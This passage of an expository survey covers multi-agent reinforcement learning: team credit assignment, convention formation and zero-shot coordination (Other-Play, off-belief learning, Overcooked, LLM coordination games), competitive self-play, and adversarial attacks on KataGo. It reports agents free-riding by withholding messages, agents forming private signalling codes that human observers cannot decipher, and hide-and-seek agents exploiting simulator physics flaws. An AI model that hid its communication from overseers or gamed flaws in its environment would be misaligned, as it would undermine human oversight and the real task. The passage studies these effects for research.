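The second task is to find the exit from a branching maze. Any agent can do this alone, so the fair comparison is with the best of N agents that trained alone for the same number of attempts. The team of four succeeded in 89.6% of trials and the best of four solo agents in 80.2%, a gap that is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the team led by 7.3 points, which was significant. With eight or more, the solo agents caught up, because at least one of that many independent searches nearly always finds the exit.

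Before reinforcement learning, the maze teams also learned from scripted demonstrations in which agents announced the branches they would take and reported dead ends. Without the demonstrations, the team reached 13.5% and the solo agents 15.1%.

The number task was harder for larger teams because one agent has to collect everyone's number. If each transfer works 95% of the time, an agent receives all the numbers 86% of the time in a team of four and 46% in a team of sixteen. The policy trained with four agents still succeeded about 55% of the time with eight, more than twenty times as often as the imitation method. Its lead fell to 17.7 points with twelve agents, and every method did badly with sixteen.

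*s³* also tested agents that could communicate but were each rewarded only for their own success. In the maze this made no significant difference, because teammates' reports help the agent receiving them find the exit. In the number task, success fell to 13%. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, and many agents learned to wait for others' numbers or never to send their own. Late in training, silent agents submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, but a silent agent lowered its team's chance of success by about six percentage points. The agents' reasoning mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns, so this free-riding seems to have been a habit rather than a plan.

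This is evidence against selfish rewards, which are different from individual credit. A difference reward would credit an agent for sending its number, because the team almost certainly fails without it. When every member is indispensable, a difference reward gives each agent in a successful team nearly the full reward, so its signal is almost the same as the shared reward's.

### How comparing whole teams can replace individual credit

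Under a team-level advantage, the effects on a useless action cancel over many attempts, as they did for the robot that spun in a corner, but the effects on a useful action add up. Suppose four of eight teams succeed, so the advantage is 0.5 for each successful team and −0.5 for each failed one, before any rescaling. If all the agents share their numbers in three of the successful teams and one of the failed teams, the advantages for sharing add up to 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Over many attempts, training reinforces whatever distinguishes successful teams from failed ones.

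*s³* recorded this process in the number task. Early in training, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. In the few teams where every agent broadcast its number exactly once, success was about 30 points higher than in teams that exchanged direct messages on the same problem. By the end, about 80% of teams broadcast this way, although training never estimated the value of any single message.

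With only eight teams, a useless greeting can easily appear in three of the four successes by chance. Averaging over many problems reduces such errors, which is one reason Avalon-M1 uses large batches.

Shared weights help too, and in the picking game we can calculate by how much. When each agent has its own parameter, the noise in its update is √(N − 1) times the average update, or ten times with 101 agents. Now let all the agents share one parameter θ. Write X for the number of agents that pick 1, minus N/2. The advantage is then X, and the agents' separate contributions to the update also add up to X, so

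$$\text{update}\;\propto\; X\cdot X = X^2$$

This is never negative. If most agents pick 1, the reward is above average and training reinforces the majority's choice. If most pick 0, the reward is below average and training discourages that choice. Every attempt therefore moves the policy in the right direction or leaves it unchanged, and the noise is never more than about 1.4 times the average update, regardless of team size.

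The calculation relies on every agent needing to learn the same thing. It fits the number task well, because all the agents have to learn to share once and then listen. A programmer and a reviewer have less to learn from each other's attempts, even if they share weights.

### Why agents can still become idle

Neither result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' finding that the reasoner in ReMA stopped contributing. ReMA's planner could solve many problems alone. If a blank reply is as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, its rewards and penalties cancel, and training does not discourage it. In the number task, a silent agent nearly always causes a failure, so teams with a silent agent score worse when training compares them. Avalon-M1's deadline gives its specialists' work a value that the reasoner's turns in ReMA didn't have.

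A rising team score is also weak evidence that every agent contributes, since ReMA's average score rose too. Avalon-M1's specialists certainly do some work, but in long tasks the amount of code an organisation writes grows only as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling them adds about a third. This is partly because some of these tasks have a fixed amount to build and the chief executive's own output flattens the curve. On the olympiad proofs, the score was 45.2% with a limit of four specialists and 39.0% with a limit of eight. Because hiring too few specialists is penalised, a large organisation may contain members it doesn't need. Zarov and colleagues did not remove specialists one at a time to see whether the score fell, as a difference reward would require.

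Neither project trained the same team with individual credit for comparison, so their results show that a team-level advantage can be enough, but not that agents learn as fast or as well with it as with the alternatives. *s³* covers two tasks with one training run per condition, and it acknowledges that each agent's signal gets noisier as the team grows. Zarov and colleagues say it is unclear whether their approach alone would work for organisations with hundreds of agents.

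## Conventions that fail with new partners

A team whose members all contribute can still fail when an unfamiliar agent replaces one of them. During training, agents may adopt a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if everyone follows it. For example, a robot might learn to wait for its partner to circle a heavy box twice before acting. Because the training score doesn't reveal such failures, researchers test for them with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with such a partner on the first attempt.

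### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players have no shared labels for the levers, so they can't coordinate on, say, the leftmost one.

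Two agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.0. Chance early in training decides which one, so another pair will probably settle on a different lever. When agents from two such pairs play together, they choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the lever with that reward, which is the only one that agents who haven't trained together can tell apart from the rest. But self-play doesn't lead agents to choose it, because a pair that trains together can get 1.0 by agreeing on any other lever.

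Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, looks for

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers for one of the agents in every round of training. If each agent picks the 0.9 lever with probability q, they both pick it with probability q². They both pick one of the others with probability (1 − q)², but the shuffling means that those choices match only one time in nine. The average reward is therefore

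$$0.9\,q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

which is 0.11 at q = 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, at q = 1.

| Pair | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Two self-play agents trained together | 1.0 |
| Two self-play agents trained separately | 0.11 |
| Two Other-Play agents, trained together or separately | 0.9 |
| One self-play agent and one Other-Play agent | 0 |

As the last row shows, Other-Play helps only if the new partner uses it too. The designer also has to list the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. Some symmetries are easy to find, such as the agents' names, which *s³* randomised.

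### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. In each of five colours, the team has to play cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each agent.

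Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the networks and the random starting points. SAD was the strongest learning method for the game at the time. The "card task" is extra training in predicting whether a card is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With own partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
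| SAD with card task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score almost equally well when agents play with the partners they trained with. With new partners, the SAD agents lose nearly all their points. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points and ran out of lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck, tied in two and did worse in three.

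The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with people. It may still predict how well agents from different developers will work together if they use the same method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used 11 versions of the code to train Other-Play agents on Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners trained using the same version and 4.85 with partners trained using a different one.

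### How a signal acquires a private meaning

Shuffling the colours does not eliminate every code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Such codes arise because the shared reward depends on whether a message works, regardless of whether an outsider could understand it.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob can try to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Before Bob chooses, Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point.

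Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and, by chance, Alice turns the light on for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs. When the light is on, guessing "cat" earns Bob an average of 10 × 0.55 − 10 × 0.45 = 1 point, which is better than declining, so training makes that guess more likely. Alice then earns more points by turning the light on for cats more often, which makes Bob's guess more reliable. The pair ends up with a perfect code and scores 10 every time.

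Another training run arrives by chance at the opposite code. Agents from different runs therefore score 10 about half the time and −10 the other half, averaging 0, although they could always score 5 by removing the wall.

Codes like these make a team's play hard for people to understand. In Hanabi, a hint of "blue" truthfully identifies the blue cards, but *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how trained partners can use it to mean "play your leftmost card". Someone who knows the rules and sees every message would still miss the instruction. The developers of Other-Play recorded 1,000 games per agent and tabulated which action followed each hint to decipher their agents' codes. This method gives only a rough translation, and it has to be repeated for each training run because the codes vary between runs.

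### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning prevents such codes from forming by changing how agents interpret what their partner has done. Each agent learns as though all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀, while all future actions will come from the policy π₁ that it is learning:

$$Q(a\mid h)=\mathbb E_{s\sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\big[\text{return if the agent does } a \text{ and everyone then follows } \pi_1\big]$$

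B is the agent's belief about the true state, given its history h and the assumption that π₀ produced the past actions.

At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A random Alice would turn the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he declines for 0.5. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the wall, because Bob will make good use of what he sees. Every training run therefore learns to remove the wall. If Alice were simply trained with a random partner, she would end the game for only 1 point, because a random Bob would waste the information.

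Each level's policy becomes π₀ for the next level. A second-level Hanabi player assumes that its partner gives useful hints, so it can infer more from a hint than the facts the hint states. This brings conventions back, but every training run should derive the same ones. Hu and colleagues tested the agents with each other and with Clone Bot, which imitates recorded human games.

| Method | With own partner | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
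|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a pair can reach almost 21 points without any conventions. By level 4, the agents play as well with agents from another run as Other-Play agents do with their own partners. They also score about twice as much as Other-Play agents when paired with Clone Bot, which imitates a human but can't adapt to its partner as people do.

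The guarantee of a single answer applies to games where players take turns. If they move at the same time, as in the lever game, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. A simpler approach is to reward randomness during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for policies stored as tables, a large enough reward for randomness leads every run to the same policy. With neural networks, the approach set a new record for Hanabi cross-play. However, the policy it finds isn't always the best one that separately trained agents could share.

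### Cooking with people

In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it for a shared reward. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used the game to test whether agents trained only with other agents could cooperate with people.

Researchers recorded pairs of people playing a cooperative cooking game, with about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook alongside this imitation. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a population of agents that learned together. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01)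 and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It clearly outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

The self-play agents had developed habits that worked only with partners like themselves. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to go round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. People gradually learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in tests with simulated humans.

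In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoid the expense of recording people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves each one at the start, middle and end of its training. A new agent then learns to cook with all 96 fixed partners. The partners have different conventions and levels of skill, so the new agent has to adapt to whichever one it gets.

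In this study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Fictitious Co-Play had the highest average score (p < 0.001 against every alternative), and people preferred it to all the others. It outperformed an agent trained with a model that imitated people, although that model had learned from only half of the five games recorded in each kitchen.

The new agent did much better with new partners when it had trained with less skilled agents as well as fully trained ones. With a simulated human, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with fully trained agents. With a partner that acted at random, it averaged 8.6, compared with 1.0.

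### More partners or more kitchens

A pool of self-play partners can still lack some human behaviours. In one kitchen in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), tomato soup takes more work than onion soup for the same reward. The self-play partners therefore all make onion soup, and an agent trained with them spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. Adding partners from more runs with the same reward is unlikely to help, because that reward gives them no incentive to use tomatoes.

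A designer can also build the pool to include a wider range of conventions. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), adds partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with those already in the pool. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. CoMeDi was the only method with which they scored higher, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.045).

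Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent in many different kitchens, which might force self-play to find more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, training an agent only with itself and using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. A habit such as "go to the third square from the left" is useless when the layout keeps changing, so the agent has to learn rules based on where the pots, ingredients and partner are.

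Eighty people tested the agents in two kitchens where Fictitious Co-Play and E3T had trained but the new agent had not. E3T adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains the agent to predict them. The new agent scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play and lower than E3T, but people rated it the better partner, and it bumped into them least often. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored 0.

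Training in varied kitchens doesn't prevent every convention. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested a task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Even when the goals move, the agents still have to choose which one to meet at, much as in the lever game. The agent trained by self-play on many maps did well on new maps, but with new partners on new maps it scored only about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a varied pool of partners.

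That second agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of five alternatives, which included Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and Jha and colleagues' method but not E3T. Without the prediction task, it performed clearly worse with unfamiliar agents.

### Does a common language solve the problem?

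Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same human writing, so they might share its conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games. The agents were prompted to aim for a high score with independently developed partners.

In the cat-and-dog game, mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the choice of code was arbitrary, then settled on "on" for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong.

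Shared knowledge can suggest several equally natural codes. Alphabetical order pairs "off" with cat and "on" with dog. A model can also pair "off" with cat by treating off and on as 0 and 1, or pair "on" with cat by matching "light on" to the first option. The alphabetical order of the animals also reverses in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Sometimes agents can use the wording of a game to coordinate. In one game, models that wrote complete strategies as computer code matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2, and almost always coordinated. Older methods that ignore the labels take a lower, safe reward in that game. In a game of hints and guesses, models that chose each move directly did as well as people. But models can make different choices when a label favours one option and the rewards favour another. When one lever gave a slightly higher reward and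 another had a big red arrow on it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the one with the higher reward.

Playing with a copy of itself didn't reliably help a model either. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games when paired with themselves. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and turned the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information. More capable models don't reliably do better. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while the small Qwen3-14B almost always removes it.

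Agents that reason alike can also fail to coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model choose targets simultaneously, without exchanging messages. Some targets needed exactly one agent and others needed all of them. If two agents choose independently among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time, and less often if both favour the same target. Agents succeeded 71.1% of the time when asked to predict each other. The rate rose to 99.6% when the prompt instead told them to work out whether each target had to be shared or divided, and to use their publicly known roles to decide who took what.

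Some evidence suggests that mixed teams of language models do better in Hanabi than the reinforcement learners did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams that combined the two scored in between. Their scores did not collapse as SAD's did, from 24 points to 2.5, perhaps because the two models had not been trained together on the game and so had no chance to develop a private code. But these are preliminary results from fairly weak players. In a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that most failures came from conventions that only one player was following. For example, a player receiving a hint often assumed that it should play every hinted card, when its partner had not meant that.

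Hayler and colleagues propose that all developers add the same short set of principles to their agents' prompts. Under these principles, agents should avoid any signal they could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles they could just as well reverse. With these instructions, mixed pairs in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. When paired with themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2 in five. Like Other-Play, the approach depends on everyone adopting the same rule. It can also make agents too cautious. In games that gave them time to establish a convention as they played, they kept choosing the safe option instead.

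## What competitive self-play teaches and what it misses

Agents trained together on a shared reward can settle into habits that work only with each other, because each adapts to its partner. An opponent also adapts, but it gains by making the other side's habits fail. Training against such opponents has produced some of the most skilful policies in machine learning, including teams that cooperate well. However, a policy that performs well against copies of itself can still lose badly to an unfamiliar opponent.

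### How the opponent keeps pace

When a policy in self-play discovers a move that wins more games, training makes the move more likely, and the opponent, being a copy, starts using it too. The win rate falls back to about half, and the policy can raise it again only by learning to counter its own new move.

Evenly matched games also give group-based training more signal, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If a policy beats its opponent 99% of the time, it wins every game in about 92% of groups of eight. Against an equal opponent, fewer than 1% of groups have the same winner in all eight games.

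In self-play between teams, a team whose members get in each other's way loses to a version that coordinates slightly better, so training rewards teamwork as well as individual play. But competition doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

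Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. At each later step, every hider received 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. One visible hider therefore lowered the reward of its whole team. The reward did not depend directly on how the agents used boxes or ramps.

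The strategies developed in six stages:

1. **Running and chasing.** The hiders fled and the seekers pursued them.
2. **Forts.** After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter.
3. **Ramps.** About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. **Ramp defence.** Within another 10 million games, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.
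5. **Box surfing.** After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. **Surf defence.** The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. The hiders also learned to divide the work, often by each bringing a box to the building site. When defending against surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The third hider added less than the second, but both teams locked more boxes than one agent had time to lock.

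Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted forts but not surfing. Surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore grab it and push itself and the box along together.

The agents also found other flaws. Packt Hub summarises a list of them from OpenAI, where the researchers worked. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly, so the final game deducted 10 points for going too far.

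Competition gives both sides a reason to search for flaws in the simulator and adapt to them. In the sixth stage, the agents learn to lock every box. This is a sensible defence only if boxes can be surfed, so the agents would not need the skill in a more accurate simulator.

Reward alone was a poor measure of progress. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop surfing, because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same world, with further training on each. On three of the tasks, including placing boxes on marked sites, these agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch. They learned slightly more slowly than those agents to build a shelter around an object, although hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect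 that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

Competition sets the difficulty, but the designer still has to decide how to reward the members of each team. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its training moved gradually from individual rewards to shared ones.

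Some rewards, such as those for winning or destroying a building, went to every hero on the team. Others, such as those for gaining gold or staying alive, went to the hero concerned. A setting called team spirit, written τ, then blended each hero's reward ρᵢ with the team's average:

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho$$

Each hero keeps its own reward at τ = 0, and all five receive the team's average at τ = 1. The program also subtracted the opposing team's average reward to keep the game zero-sum.

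The table shows what happens to a point that one hero earns individually. The noise column gives the typical size of the teammates' combined contribution to a hero's reward, relative to the hero's own contribution. It assumes that the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by equal amounts.

| Team spirit | Share kept by the hero | Share for each teammate | Relative noise from teammates | Points a teammate must gain to justify giving up one |
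|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

With a low setting, a hero can easily learn which of its own actions earn reward, but it has little incentive to give up gold that a teammate could use better. A high setting makes the hero's reward properly reflect the teammate's gain, but the learning signal is much noisier. Berner and colleagues therefore began with 0.3 and raised the setting during training, to 0.8 in one long run and 1.0 in another.

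Smaller experiments support starting with a low team spirit. A value of 0 worked best at the very beginning, though 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best later, since it matches the team's real goal, but these experiments covered only early training.

### Why the latest opponent is not enough

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can go wrong. Suppose the current policy always plays rock. A new policy trained only to beat it learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor in every game, but the policies cycle, and from the third onward each one loses every game to the version from two steps earlier.

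Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, responds to the whole history instead. If past policies have played rock once and paper three times, scissors averages 0.5 against that history, paper 0.25 and rock −0.75, so the next policy plays scissors. The best response keeps changing, but less and less often, and each move's share of the history approaches one third. No opponent can beat that mixture on average. This guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, not to the latest one, which may still play only scissors.

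In large games, designers approximate this by keeping a pool of past versions. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Whenever it beat an older version, that version became less likely to be chosen again, so the older opponents it faced tended to be ones that were still hard to beat. Berner and colleagues used this mix to try to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle most opponents because it needs only a narrow strategy to beat its most recent self.

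A pool of past opponents does not always remove the cycle. If the latest opponent plays rock and the older ones are split equally among the three moves, paper still averages 0.8 under OpenAI Five's mix, so the policy would keep cycling. The pool is more useful in games where one policy can do well against both the latest and older opponents.

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, went further by training some agents to find weaknesses in others. Its main agents practised against one another and against past versions, especially those they still had trouble beating. One group of "exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, and another looked for weaknesses in the whole pool of agents. Frozen copies of the exploiters joined the pool, so a main agent had to address the weaknesses they had found to improve its results.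 In rock-paper-scissors, this would mean training an agent to play scissors as soon as the main agent settled on paper, then keeping it as an opponent.

### The attacks on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and normally plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its developers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

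In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo so that it could not adapt, and started the attacker with a random network. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required a working copy of KataGo but not access to the network's weights. A random player would almost always lose to the finished KataGo, so the attacker first faced early versions, then later ones, and finally versions with more and more search.

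The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule to KataGo that prevented early passing. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version, so the researchers trained a new attacker.

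The new attacker found a deeper problem. It makes a group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker encircles from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

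This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on expensive home equipment. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it.

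People can use the strategy without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other people have since used the same idea to beat several more leading Go programs.

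KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This protected it from the original attacker, but the attacker began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The 27% in the table below, for attacks that target rings, comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same project.

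| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

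The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker that had not seen the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against one fixed attack also took relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But every defended version still lost to some newly trained attacker, usually through a variation on the ring that a person would find no harder to handle. The December 2023 version also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an attacker that exploited an unrelated weakness and got it to give away two stones for no benefit.

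Self-play is a plausible explanation for the weakness. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, its copy does too, so neither side learns to attack one and training doesn't correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause because changing the network had not removed the weakness.

Self-play can't be the only cause of this vulnerability, because a convolutional network trained only on human games was also vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared that network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers, after training both on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, the new design cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. Human games may contain too few such rings to learn from, as self-play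 games do. The improvement was measured on a fixed set of games, and KataGo's earlier defences had also worked against fixed attacks before new attackers defeated them.

### What the minimax guarantee requires

In any symmetric zero-sum game, a policy averages 0 against a copy of itself, because whatever one copy wins, the other loses. This is true even of a rock-paper-scissors policy that always plays paper, which loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. A policy's score against itself therefore doesn't limit how badly it can lose to others. KataGo wins half of its games against itself but won under 3% against the attacker.

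A real guarantee has to consider the worst opponent. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff of policy π against opponent σ. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem says that

$$\max_\pi\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)=\min_\sigma\max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma)=v$$

where v is the value of the game and both players may choose their moves at random. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst result falls below this value:

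$$v-\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, and playing each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0.

To have the guarantee, a policy must therefore do well enough against every possible opponent, including those unlike any past copy of itself. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play converge to such a policy. Real training stops long before that in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reviews a related problem in programs that learn as KataGo does. When every training game begins from the normal starting position, these programs get little practice with important later positions, and they can become champions without learning perfect play.

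In practice, researchers can only search for an opponent that does well. A successful attack shows only that a policy is at least that exploitable, so a failed search proves very little. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, Berner and colleagues let the public play it for four days to see whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that people abandoned. This is good evidence of its strength against people, but no one had trained an attacker against a frozen copy, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

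A policy that is guaranteed to be safe against everyone may not take full advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tries to combine safety with exploiting weak opponents in small poker games. Its agent trains against a league of its best versions and uses the record of earlier hands to adapt to its opponent. It made large gains against deliberately flawed players while staying competitive with equilibrium strategies.

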